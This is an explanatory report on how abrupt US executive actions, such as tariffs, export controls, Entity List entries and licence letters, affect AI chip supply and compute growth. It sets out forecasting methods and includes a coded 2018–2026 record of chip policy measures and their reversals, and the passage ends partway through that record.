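# How abrupt executive policy affects AI chip supply and the pace of AI, and how to forecast it

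## What is being forecast: AI chips, data centres and policy that changes abruptly

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. People in the field call the processing capacity of these chips "compute". Developers want more of it than they can buy, and AI progress depends heavily on its growth.

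Governments treat these chips as strategic goods. They put tariffs on them, subsidise the factories that make them, and impose export controls. Export controls are rules that forbid sending an item, or giving access to it, without government permission (a licence). In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The executive branch can change many of these measures without a new statute, by order, proclamation, agency rule, letter or licence decision. Such changes can take effect within days, while a chip factory takes years to build. To forecast how an abrupt change affects AI, a forecaster has to know where the chips come from, how many there would have been without the change, and exactly what changed in the policy.

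### From a design to a running model

The American firms Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which etches them onto silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan, with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nearly all of the world's AI chips pass through TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide by the research group Epoch AI. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, depends on a separate supply chain because US controls restricted its access to TSMC.

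TSMC cuts each wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Each die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's supply. TSMC then joins dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the packaged chips into servers, with much of this work done in Taiwan and Mexico. The servers go into data centres, most of which belong to five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) or to smaller cloud companies. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute in these data centres.

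| Step | Main places | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | US, China | About two years between Nvidia generations |
| Logic die | Taiwan, with Dutch machines | Ready 8–14 weeks before the finished chip ships |
| Memory | South Korea, US | Enters the package 8–16 weeks before shipping |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Starts 6–10 weeks before shipping |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | Worldwide | About half a year |
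| Installation | Wherever the data centre stands | Half a quarter to two quarters after sale |
| New data centre | Mostly US | 1–2 years; 2–3 for the largest |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | Mostly Taiwan | About 2 years |
| New leading-edge factory | Taiwan, US, Japan | 4–5 years |

The manufacturing lags come from Epoch AI's model of chip components, the installation lag from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the purchasing and building times from its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. These are central estimates, and some builders are much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process and plans volume production there in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). That is well under four years, though TSMC may have decided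 to build the factory long before it told investors.

The table implies that the chips at stake within a year of an executive action are mostly ones for which TSMC and the memory makers have already set aside capacity. Policy can tax these chips, redirect them or leave them stuck in a warehouse, but it can hardly increase their number. A measure meant to bring more factories to the United States cannot add computing capacity for several years.

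### Whose supply

Compute supply is the capacity of the AI chips available to a given actor on a given date, and it varies greatly between actors. Because a new chip may do the work of several old ones, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

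Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Data centres were running 16 million of them at that point if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

A country's share of AI compute can sensibly be measured in at least two ways, by location and by ownership. By location, customs-based estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips* put 72% of the compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. By ownership, Epoch AI credits the five hyperscalers alone with 71%, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's guide gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled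 into China through 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This uncertainty carries into any forecast of Chinese supply.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.00 million and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 0.62 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million, which is 38% of running compute on the one-quarter lag and half of it on the two-quarter lag. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the total. If two developers with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, they will hold about 80% within five years. For now, a rich developer facing a shortage can outbid other buyers, but this will protect it less as the leaders' share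 rises.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, shows how much these answers can differ. The United States extended its controls to the H20 in April 2025, and shipments fell from about 362,000 chips in the first quarter of that year to 17,000 in the third, according to Epoch AI's sales data. The first-quarter shipments came to 54,000 H100-equivalents, which was 2% of the worldwide compute in the data for that quarter but 29% of the combined total for H20s and Huawei's chips. Losing the H20 was therefore a serious loss for China, though it made little difference to world supply.

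### The baseline

To work out how much AI chip capacity a policy took away, a forecaster needs to estimate what capacity would have been without it. Forecasters usually start from Epoch AI's trend, in which AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months.

Epoch AI bases the figure on chip sales, which it has to estimate because few companies disclose how many chips they ship. For Nvidia, it splits AI computing revenue among chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by an estimated price ($25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024). For Google's TPU, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and an estimated production cost per chip. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It then converts everything to H100-equivalents and fits a straight line to the logarithm of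 quarterly sales. The slope of the line gives the growth rate.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided one check on the method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is 15% below Huang's figure, a gap that 3.3-fold annual growth would close in about seven weeks. Epoch does not adjust for delays in putting chips into service or for the retirement of old ones, and judges that neither changes the growth rate much.

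Growth has slowed since. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023, when customers rushed to buy the H100. The 3.3-fold average includes that rush. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. It also reports 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running AI agents, using an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, so the growth rate depends on the unit too. For a forecast that starts now, 2.5 or 2.6 is a better baseline for compute in H100-equivalents than the 3.3 that most older analyses will use.

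Whichever number a forecaster uses, it already reflects some policy. The US has controlled sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and almost the whole trend formed under those controls. Subtracting their effect from the trend would count them twice, so only changes to the controls call for an adjustment.

### Stock and flow

Stock is the compute that exists at a given moment, and flow is what factories deliver over a period. In most industries with long-lived equipment, a year's deliveries are a small part of the stock, but the stock of AI chips grows so fast that a year's deliveries are a large part of it.

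If the stock of chips grows by a factor *g* in a year and none retire, that year's deliveries make up 1 − 1/*g* of the stock at the end of the year. For example, if 100 units grow 3.3-fold to 330, then 230 of them, or 70%, are new. The share is 60% at 2.5-fold growth and 9% at 10% growth. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million of them arrived that year. If deliveries in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the stock will reach roughly 53 million, and more than 60% of it will be under a year old.

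Suppose a policy blocks a fifth of one year's deliveries in the 3.3-fold case. The stock ends the year at 284 units instead of 330, which is 14% lower and about a month and a half behind schedule. If 3.3-fold growth then resumes, the 14% gap is permanent. This is a level shock, a one-time loss that doesn't change the later growth rate. If the factories instead deliver next year exactly what they had planned, the gap narrows to about 4%. A growth shock is a lasting change in the growth rate. A fall from 3.3-fold to 3.0-fold leaves the stock 9% below schedule after one year, a smaller gap than in the level shock, but 25% below after three. Much of the disagreement about a given policy comes from people assuming different patterns, often without saying so.

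The time it takes to install chips delays all of these effects. At the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running, so a sudden stop in deliveries would have taken a quarter or two to affect developers.

### Level, volatility and uncertainty

"Policy" in such forecasts covers three quantities that affect chip supply in different ways. The policy level is the rule in force on a given date, such as a 25% tariff or a ban on selling the H20 to China. Policy volatility is how often and how much the rules change, including reversals. Policy uncertainty is how unsure people are about future rules, whether or not the rules change.

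A tariff that stays at 10% all year and one that alternates each month between zero and 20% have the same average level, but only the second is volatile. If the government publishes the alternating schedule in advance, importers face volatility without uncertainty and will land their goods in the tariff-free months. If it chooses between the two rates by coin toss each month, they face both. A government can also create high uncertainty with no volatility by keeping a tariff at 10% all year while threatening every week to double it.

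Chip policy towards China has been volatile. After the first broad controls in October 2022, the United States tightened them in 2023, extended them to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. Such changes leave companies with chips they cannot sell. According to a Reuters report cited in Epoch AI's component model, Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably to sell to Chinese customers once Washington allowed it. That was more compute than xAI had in total. A measure of the policy's level on a single date would not show this stockpile. Uncertainty is harder to observe than volatility because it makes firms delay decisions, especially about factories and data centres that take years to pay back.

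### Limits that have nothing to do with policy

Chip supply can fall short of a forecast even without a policy change, and the bottleneck can shift quickly. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC's packaging capacity then roughly doubled, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the shortage moved to memory, where Epoch expects it to last through 2027. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. An AI chip designer short of wafers could therefore outbid the makers of phone chips, but one short of memory had almost nobody left to outbid.

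By March 2026 wafers were scarce as well. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described shortages of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, memory and data-centre space. In June TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that demand had exceeded what the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Electricity and money can also limit AI growth, but neither seems to be the tightest limit at present. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts, a data centre needs roughly twice what its chips draw, and chips go unused without power. Epoch expects capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. However, an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In October, TSMC told investors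 that demand exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. It said this after checking its customers' finances and sending a team to examine American power supply. TSMC had good reason to sound confident, since Asian chip shares were falling that day, but it also spends $60–64 billion a year on new capacity and would lose a lot if it were wrong.

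One of these limits can easily be mistaken for the effect of a policy. The world market for HBM shrank from about $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the next, just after Washington restricted HBM sales to China. But Epoch also attributes the quarterly swings to new product launches, delays while customers qualified a new type of memory, and buyers having ordered early, and the quarterly estimates are rough. The lull before Rubin could be misread in the same way if a new tariff coincided with it.

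Forecasters are as likely to make the opposite error, which is to treat a measure as harmless because it has not yet reduced supply. When memory limits how many chips anyone can make, a moderate tariff may raise the price of a data centre without reducing world chip output, and an export ban may mostly shift memory from one country's chip designers to another's. Neither measure will appear to reduce world supply while the shortage lasts, and the tariff may begin to reduce it only when memory becomes plentiful.

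## Listing the powers a president can use, and what can stop them

Whether a government can change chip supply by a given date depends first on the law. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs and regulate foreign trade, and Congress has delegated parts of that power to the executive in separate statutes, each with its own conditions, limits and delays. A forecaster starts by listing the powers that could affect chips before the forecast ends and noting how fast each works.

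Five tariff powers matter most. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president control foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 covers imports that threaten national security. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers balance-of-payments deficits, and Section 301 of the same act covers unfair practices by other countries. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 covers countries that discriminate against American goods. Liu (2026) adds safeguards and anti-dumping duties, but these usually start with a complaint from an American industry about a particular product.

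The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises export controls, which BIS applies in four main ways. It can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It can tell a single company by letter that certain sales now need a licence. It can add a foreign organisation to the Entity List, so that exporters need a licence to supply it. It can also attach conditions to a licence, such as a cap on quantity.

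A Congressional Research Service guide (2026) and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump's Tariffs Could Survive the Supreme Court Ruling* explain the tariff statutes. The export-control rows below follow the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's rulebook.

| Power | What must happen first | How soon it can bind | Does it expire? | How it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA tariff | President declares an emergency | Days | With the emergency, which the president can renew each year | Supreme Court ended it on 20 February 2026 |
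| Section 122 tariff, up to 15% | President finds a serious payments deficit | Four days in February 2026 | After 150 days, unless Congress extends it | Expiry, proclamation or court ruling |
| Section 301 tariff, no cap | US Trade Representative (USTR) investigates and makes a finding | Several months to a year | After four years, unless someone asks to continue it | USTR decision or court ruling |
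| Section 232 tariff, no cap | Commerce Department investigates | 144–289 days in four recent cases; days once the investigation is over | No | Proclamation |
| Section 338 tariff, up to 50% | President finds discrimination | 30 days | No | Proclamation or court ruling |
| Interim final rule | BIS drafts it and consults other agencies | Same day to a few weeks | Only if the rule sets a date | New rule, or a decision not to enforce |
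| Letter to one company | BIS writes it | On receipt | Only if the letter sets a date | Second letter, or a licence |
| Entity List entry | Majority vote of a committee of several departments | On publication | No | Unanimous vote of the same committee |
| Licence condition | Exporter applies for a licence | When BIS issues the licence | With the licence, usually after four years | BIS can amend, suspend or revoke without notice |

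Nearly all of the delay in using Sections 232 and 301 comes from the investigation. *Tariff Exemptions* (2026), from the think tank American Action Forum, reports that Commerce took 289 days to investigate semiconductors. That investigation led to the 25% chip tariff of January 2026, which exempts chips imported for US data centres. Now that the investigation is complete, the president can raise the rate or narrow the exemption by proclamation, so Section 232 has become a fast power for chips. The list should therefore record investigations as well as statutes. In April 2026 the Forum listed open Section 232 investigations into polysilicon (the raw material for silicon wafers), critical minerals and robots.

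The list should also include powers that no president has used. In May 2025 the policy group Center Forward (2025) noted that no president had ever used Section 122, and nine months later Donald Trump used it. Section 338 went unused for 96 years until July 2026, when Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Export controls need less preparation than most tariffs. BIS released its first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022 as an interim final rule, and all were in force two weeks later. In April 2025 it extended the controls to Nvidia's H20 by writing to the company. In June 2026 a Commerce directive required a leading AI developer to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American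 ones, so it temporarily disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The directive covered models, but Commerce also licenses chip exports.

Courts are also a weaker check on export controls than on tariffs. Importers successfully sued to overturn the largest tariff programme in nearly a century. But the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the procedural law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company that receives a letter about its chips has few grounds to sue.

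### What happened when a power failed

Trump announced that programme on 2 April 2025, using IEEPA to impose tariffs of 10% to 50% on almost every trading partner. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Lawfare pointed out that the ruling did not affect a president's power under IEEPA to cut off trade with a country entirely, so the act stays on the list as a source of embargoes.

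Trump announced a flat 10% tariff under Section 122 within hours of the ruling, and it took effect on 24 February. The move was predictable. On 16 January Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had said on television that the plan was to impose 10% at once, then use Sections 301 and 232 to rebuild the rest. FDRA, a footwear trade association, quoted him in a member briefing, *Possible Plan B Tariff Scenarios* (2026).

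On 7 May the US Court of International Trade ruled by two votes to one that the replacement tariffs, imposed under Section 122, were unlawful. The case was brought by 24 states and two importers, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026). The court declined to block the tariffs for everyone, and an appeals court then suspended the judgment even for the importers who had won, according to the law firm Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026). Importers kept paying the tariffs until their 150-day limit ran out on 24 July.

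By then the government was ready to use Section 301. It put tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on imports from 60 economies, which it accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. On 25 November, after an eight-month investigation, it proposed a second set against 14 economies for what it called excess manufacturing capacity. A public hearing is scheduled for 25 January 2027. One official told reporters that these duties could start in January, according to The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026). An Associated Press report in Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) puts the start in February or March based on the hearing date, which seems more realistic.

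### How much the level of tariffs changed

The American Action Forum estimates that IEEPA tariffs raised the average US tariff rate from about 3% to 14%, and that the switch to Section 122 lowered it to 10%. The share of imports exempt from the main tariff rose from 38% to 62%. The Forum attributes the fall in the average rate to these exemptions, though the flat 10% tariff was also lower than the earlier rates on many countries' goods.

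The average tariff fell again with the switch to Section 301 in July, from 9.4% to 7.4%, according to estimates by the rating agency Fitch in BusinessToday's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4%* (2026). Only half of the drop came from the change in policy. The rest came from a change in what Americans import. Purchases of electronics and semiconductors, which are mostly exempt, were running at about $800 billion a year, up from $340 billion in 2024, while imports from China had fallen by 43%. The AI boom is thus lowering the average tariff, which makes the average a poor guide to the tariffs chip buyers face.

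Estimates of the current average tariff rate differ widely. In the last week of November, Erica York of the Tax Foundation put it at 12% (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*), while the economist Paul Krugman put it at about 7% (2026, *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*). Forecasters should take the "before" and "after" rates from the same series, because mixing series can greatly distort the measured change.

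York's series shows a fall of a little over two points since the ruling, and York expects the November proposal to reverse most of it. Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the proposal to add 1.4 points to the bank's own estimate. Before that proposal, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal watchdog, estimated in *Section 301 & 338 Tariffs Replace Less Than 60% of Lost IEEPA Revenue* that the July measures would raise about $950 billion by 2036, compared with $1.7 trillion lost through the ruling. The ruling lowered tariffs by between a seventh and a third in the first months, and the government looks likely to recover a good part of the loss about a year after the ruling.

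Semiconductors, including AI chips, were exempt from the IEEPA tariffs because they were due for a separate Section 232 tariff. The Section 122 exemptions largely copied and widened the earlier list, and the July duties kept most of it. The November notice excludes semiconductors and IT equipment, according to the Korean newspaper report *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026). Chips therefore stayed outside the general tariff while its legal basis changed twice. Anyone who lowered a forecast of chip costs after the Supreme Court ruling was adjusting for a tariff that had never applied to them.

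### Congress, allies, truces and lobbying

Congress has the most control over measures that need its vote, such as the Section 122 tariffs, which lapsed in July because Congress did not extend them. It has much less control over powers that last until Congress repeals them. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke noted in *Three Strikes* (2026) that a bill to abolish Section 338 was still in committee in July 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, has promised to use every available tool against the tariffs. But the president can veto a repeal, overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and some Democrats favour tariffs on China. A forecast that ends in 2027 should therefore give repeal a low probability.

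Foreign governments have had more success. The November proposal sets headline rates of 20% to 40%, but caps them at the levels in Trump's trade deals, which are 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The deals outlived the IEEPA tariffs that had pushed countries into them. But they bind the executive only loosely, since officials also said that rates could rise if relations worsen. Allies also have leverage over export controls, because some of the machines involved are made in their countries. The Dutch government, for example, decides on export licences for ASML's lithography machines.

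A trade truce can limit a president's actions until it expires. The one between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027. The proposed tariff rate on China is 20% if the truce holds and 40% if it collapses, on top of roughly 25% from Trump's first term. The truce also affects export controls. After agreeing to it in 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. For a chip forecast that runs past January 2027, the truce's survival probably matters more than anything Congress does, so it needs a separate branch with its own probability.

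Industry lobbying is the hardest of these to measure. The American Action Forum notes that exemptions for electronics and semiconductors benefited Apple, Nvidia and other companies that were investing tens of billions of dollars in the United States, and suggests that lobbying may be the reason. Krugman more bluntly calls the chip exemptions favours to AI companies. Both explanations fit the record, but so does the possibility that officials wanted to hold down prices and avoid taxing the same goods under two statutes. The explanations imply different risks. If companies won the exemption with investment promises, it could lapse if they break those promises, whereas an exemption meant to hold down prices should last as long as voters are angry about prices.

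### Threats, rules and court defeats

Forecasters often treat a threatened policy as if it were already in force. After the February ruling, Trump said the Section 122 tariff would rise to 15%, the legal maximum, but he had not raised it when the law firm King & Spalding wrote *How The New Tariff Landscape May Unfold*. It stayed at 10% until it expired. A forecast that used 15% would have overstated the surcharge by half for five months.

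Ignoring threats is also a mistake. On 20 July 2026 Trump signed Section 338 proclamations placing 50% duties on some Canadian goods from 19 August. Kelley Drye pointed out in *Three New Proclamations Tap into Section 338 Authority* (2026) that the 30-day wait left time to negotiate and that the duties might never start. On 8 September Trump went further and banned some Canadian imports (McClelland and Wong, *TPC Tariff Tracker*, 2026). A sensible list has separate entries for a remark, a published proposal, a signed order with a future date and a measure in force, because the chance that importers end up paying rises at each stage. It also gives the rate for the specific product. The November announcement has a headline maximum of 40% and a 15% cap for Taiwan, but the proposed duty on a Taiwanese AI chip is zero.

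The other common mistake is to treat a court defeat as the end of a policy. The Supreme Court ended the IEEPA tariffs for good, but importers faced a new general tariff four days later. Refunds of the old tariffs have offset nearly half of US tariff revenue for fiscal 2026, according to Caixin. Before lowering a forecast after a ruling, a forecaster should ask which other powers cover the same goods, whether any required investigation is finished, and whether officials have said what they would do next. In January 2026, the first and third questions already had public answers. On the second, USTR had not yet made the Section 301 findings it needed, which is why a flat 10% tariff with wider exemptions filled the gap for five months.

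## Counting how often chip policy changed and was reversed, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026 the US government took 17 major steps to restrict or tax chips, the tools and software for making them, or companies that depend on them. It undid the main effect of six of these steps within about four months. A forecaster can use this history to estimate a reversal rate, which is the chance per month that the government withdraws, suspends or substantially loosens a measure still in force.

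### Coding rules

A forecaster should set the coding rules before filling in the record, because anyone who knows how a measure ended will be tempted to bend a rule to fit it. Each row in the table below is one executive action, meaning a rule, order, letter, listing or proclamation. The table leaves out remarks and threats. The announcement date is the day the government made a signed text public, or the day a company received a letter. The binding date is the day the first sellers had to comply. A measure is "tighter" if it makes chips or chip technology harder or more expensive to obtain. If the government later extends or widens a measure by the same means, the change goes in the original row.

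The date of a reversal is the first day on which companies could again make the sales that the measure had stopped or taxed. Reversals can be full, substantial or partial. A full reversal removes the measure. A substantial reversal leaves it formally in place but ends its main effect, through a suspension, a decision not to enforce it, or licences for the sales it had blocked. A partial reversal creates an exception but keeps the main restriction. The reversal rate counts only full and substantial reversals.

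Official documents sometimes disagree about dates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives the original rule's publication date as 30 September 2025 in one paragraph and 20 September in another. The press release for the November 2026 chip rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, but the government posted the rule's text on the 16th and the rule took effect on the 19th. A ten-day error hardly matters for a measure that lasts years, but it is about a quarter of the duration of a rule that BIS suspended after six weeks.

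| Measure | Direction | Announced | Binding | What the government undid | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tariff on Chinese chips | Tighter | 7 Aug 2018 | 23 Aug 2018 | Nothing; 50% since Jan 2025 | None |
| ZTE denial order | Tighter | 16 Apr 2018 | 15 Apr 2018 | Ended it on 13 Jul 2018 | Full |
| Huawei on the Entity List | Tighter | 15 May 2019 | 16 May 2019 | Licensed support for existing networks, 20 May 2019 to 13 Aug 2020 | Partial |
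| Foreign-made chips for Huawei | Tighter | 15 May 2020 | 15 May 2020 | Nothing; wider since Aug 2020 | None |
| Chinese chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List | Tighter | 18 Dec 2020 | 18 Dec 2020 | Nothing | None |
| October 2022 controls | Tighter | 7 Oct 2022 | 7–21 Oct 2022 | Exempted foreign-owned fabs in China within a week | Partial |
| October 2023 controls | Tighter | 17 Oct 2023 | 23 Oct 2023 for Nvidia, 17 Nov for others | Opened H200 sales after 26 months | Substantial, but late |
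| December 2024 controls | Tighter | 2 Dec 2024 | 2–31 Dec 2024 | Nothing | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | 13 Jan 2025 | 13 Jan 2025; most duties due 15 May | Stopped enforcement on 13 May 2025; rescinded most of it on 19 Nov 2026 | Substantial |
| Checks on chip factories' customers | Tighter | 15 Jan 2025 | 16 Jan 2025 | Nothing; stricter since Nov 2026 | None |
| General tariff, as applied to servers | Tighter | 2 Apr 2025 | 5 Apr 2025 | Exempted servers on 11 Apr 2025 | Full |
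| H20 letter to Nvidia | Tighter | 9 Apr 2025 | 9 Apr 2025 | Granted licences from Aug 2025 | Substantial |
| Chip-design software letters | Tighter | Late May 2025 | Late May 2025 | Lifted them on 2 Jul 2025 | Full |
| End of standing permissions for fabs in China | Tighter | 29 Aug 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Granted annual licences instead | Partial |
| 50% affiliates rule | Tighter | 29 Sep 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | Suspended it on 10 Nov 2025 | Substantial |
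| 25% semiconductor tariff | Tighter | 14 Jan 2026 | 15 Jan 2026 | Nothing | None |
| H200 licensing for China | Looser | 13 Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Nothing | None |
| Remote-access rule | Tighter | 16 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | Nothing so far | None |

### ZTE and Huawei

On 15 April 2018 BIS activated a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment that had broken US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The order forbade suppliers to sell ZTE American goods. BIS activated it after finding that ZTE had rewarded employees it had promised to discipline. ZTE depended on American chips and reportedly had to stop operating, according to Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Department Terminates ZTE Denial Order Issued April 15, 2018* (2018).

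On 13 May Trump tweeted about working with China's president, Xi Jinping, on ZTE's case, according to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE*. But most sales stayed illegal until BIS ended the order on 13 July. By then ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). Commerce kept the right to reactivate the ban for ten years, but the reversal still counts as full because suppliers could sell again. Dating the reversal from the tweet would shorten the order's duration from three months to one.

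Huawei's case shows that a restriction can stay in place despite a long series of reprieves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the company and 68 affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Four days later, its *Temporary General License* (2019) gave suppliers 90 days to keep existing networks and phones working. The licence was partly meant to protect rural American phone networks that used Huawei equipment, Converge Digest reported. BIS extended it five times. With the first extension, it also added more Huawei affiliates to the list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019).

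The last extension, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2020), ran to 13 August 2020. Throughout, BIS reviewed applications for other sales with a presumption of denial. On 15 May 2020, the day the last extension took effect, BIS also began to control chips that foreign factories made with American technology to Huawei's designs, which led TSMC to stop taking Huawei's orders.

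### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule restricted China's access to chips above a performance threshold, to chip-making tools, and to Americans' help in running advanced factories. Within a week BIS gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year permissions to keep supplying their own Chinese plants. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to fall just below the threshold. The October 2023 rule changed the threshold test to cover those chips. It was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia to comply at once. The December 2024 rule restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more types of tool, and BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List the same day.

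None of these rules lost its main effect in its first year. The large retreat came on 13 January 2026, when BIS replaced a presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, list the conditions, which include a cap on shipments to China at half the volume shipped to American users. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that the change shrank the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. This retreat came too late to affect a first-year rate, but it is substantial, so a count over the rule's whole life has to include it.

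### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country tier, and controlled some AI model weights. Industry and allied governments objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

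Replacing the Diffusion Rule took 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the result as a mixture of removal and tightening. The November 2026 rule rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps its exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide control of certain foreign-made chips. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes many US-headquartered buyers there. It also requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain one, so the requirement applies to them from February 2027.

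Sources disagree about what the period of non-enforcement changed. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, says it let billions of dollars of restricted Nvidia chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that BIS had confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence, and that Trump officials denied there had ever been a gap. If the officials are right, BIS only restated an existing rule in May 2026, which does not count as an event. If Reuters is right, the May 2025 decision loosened more than the Diffusion Rule itself. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of past deployments contestable. The record therefore has no row for May 2026, and a forecaster should revisit that choice if a court or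 an enforcement case settles the question.

### Letters, permissions and affiliates

In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, requiring licences for sales to China. Engineers cannot design a modern chip without this software. BIS lifted the requirement about five weeks later, on 2 July, during trade talks with Beijing. A chip designer would need longer than that to switch suppliers.

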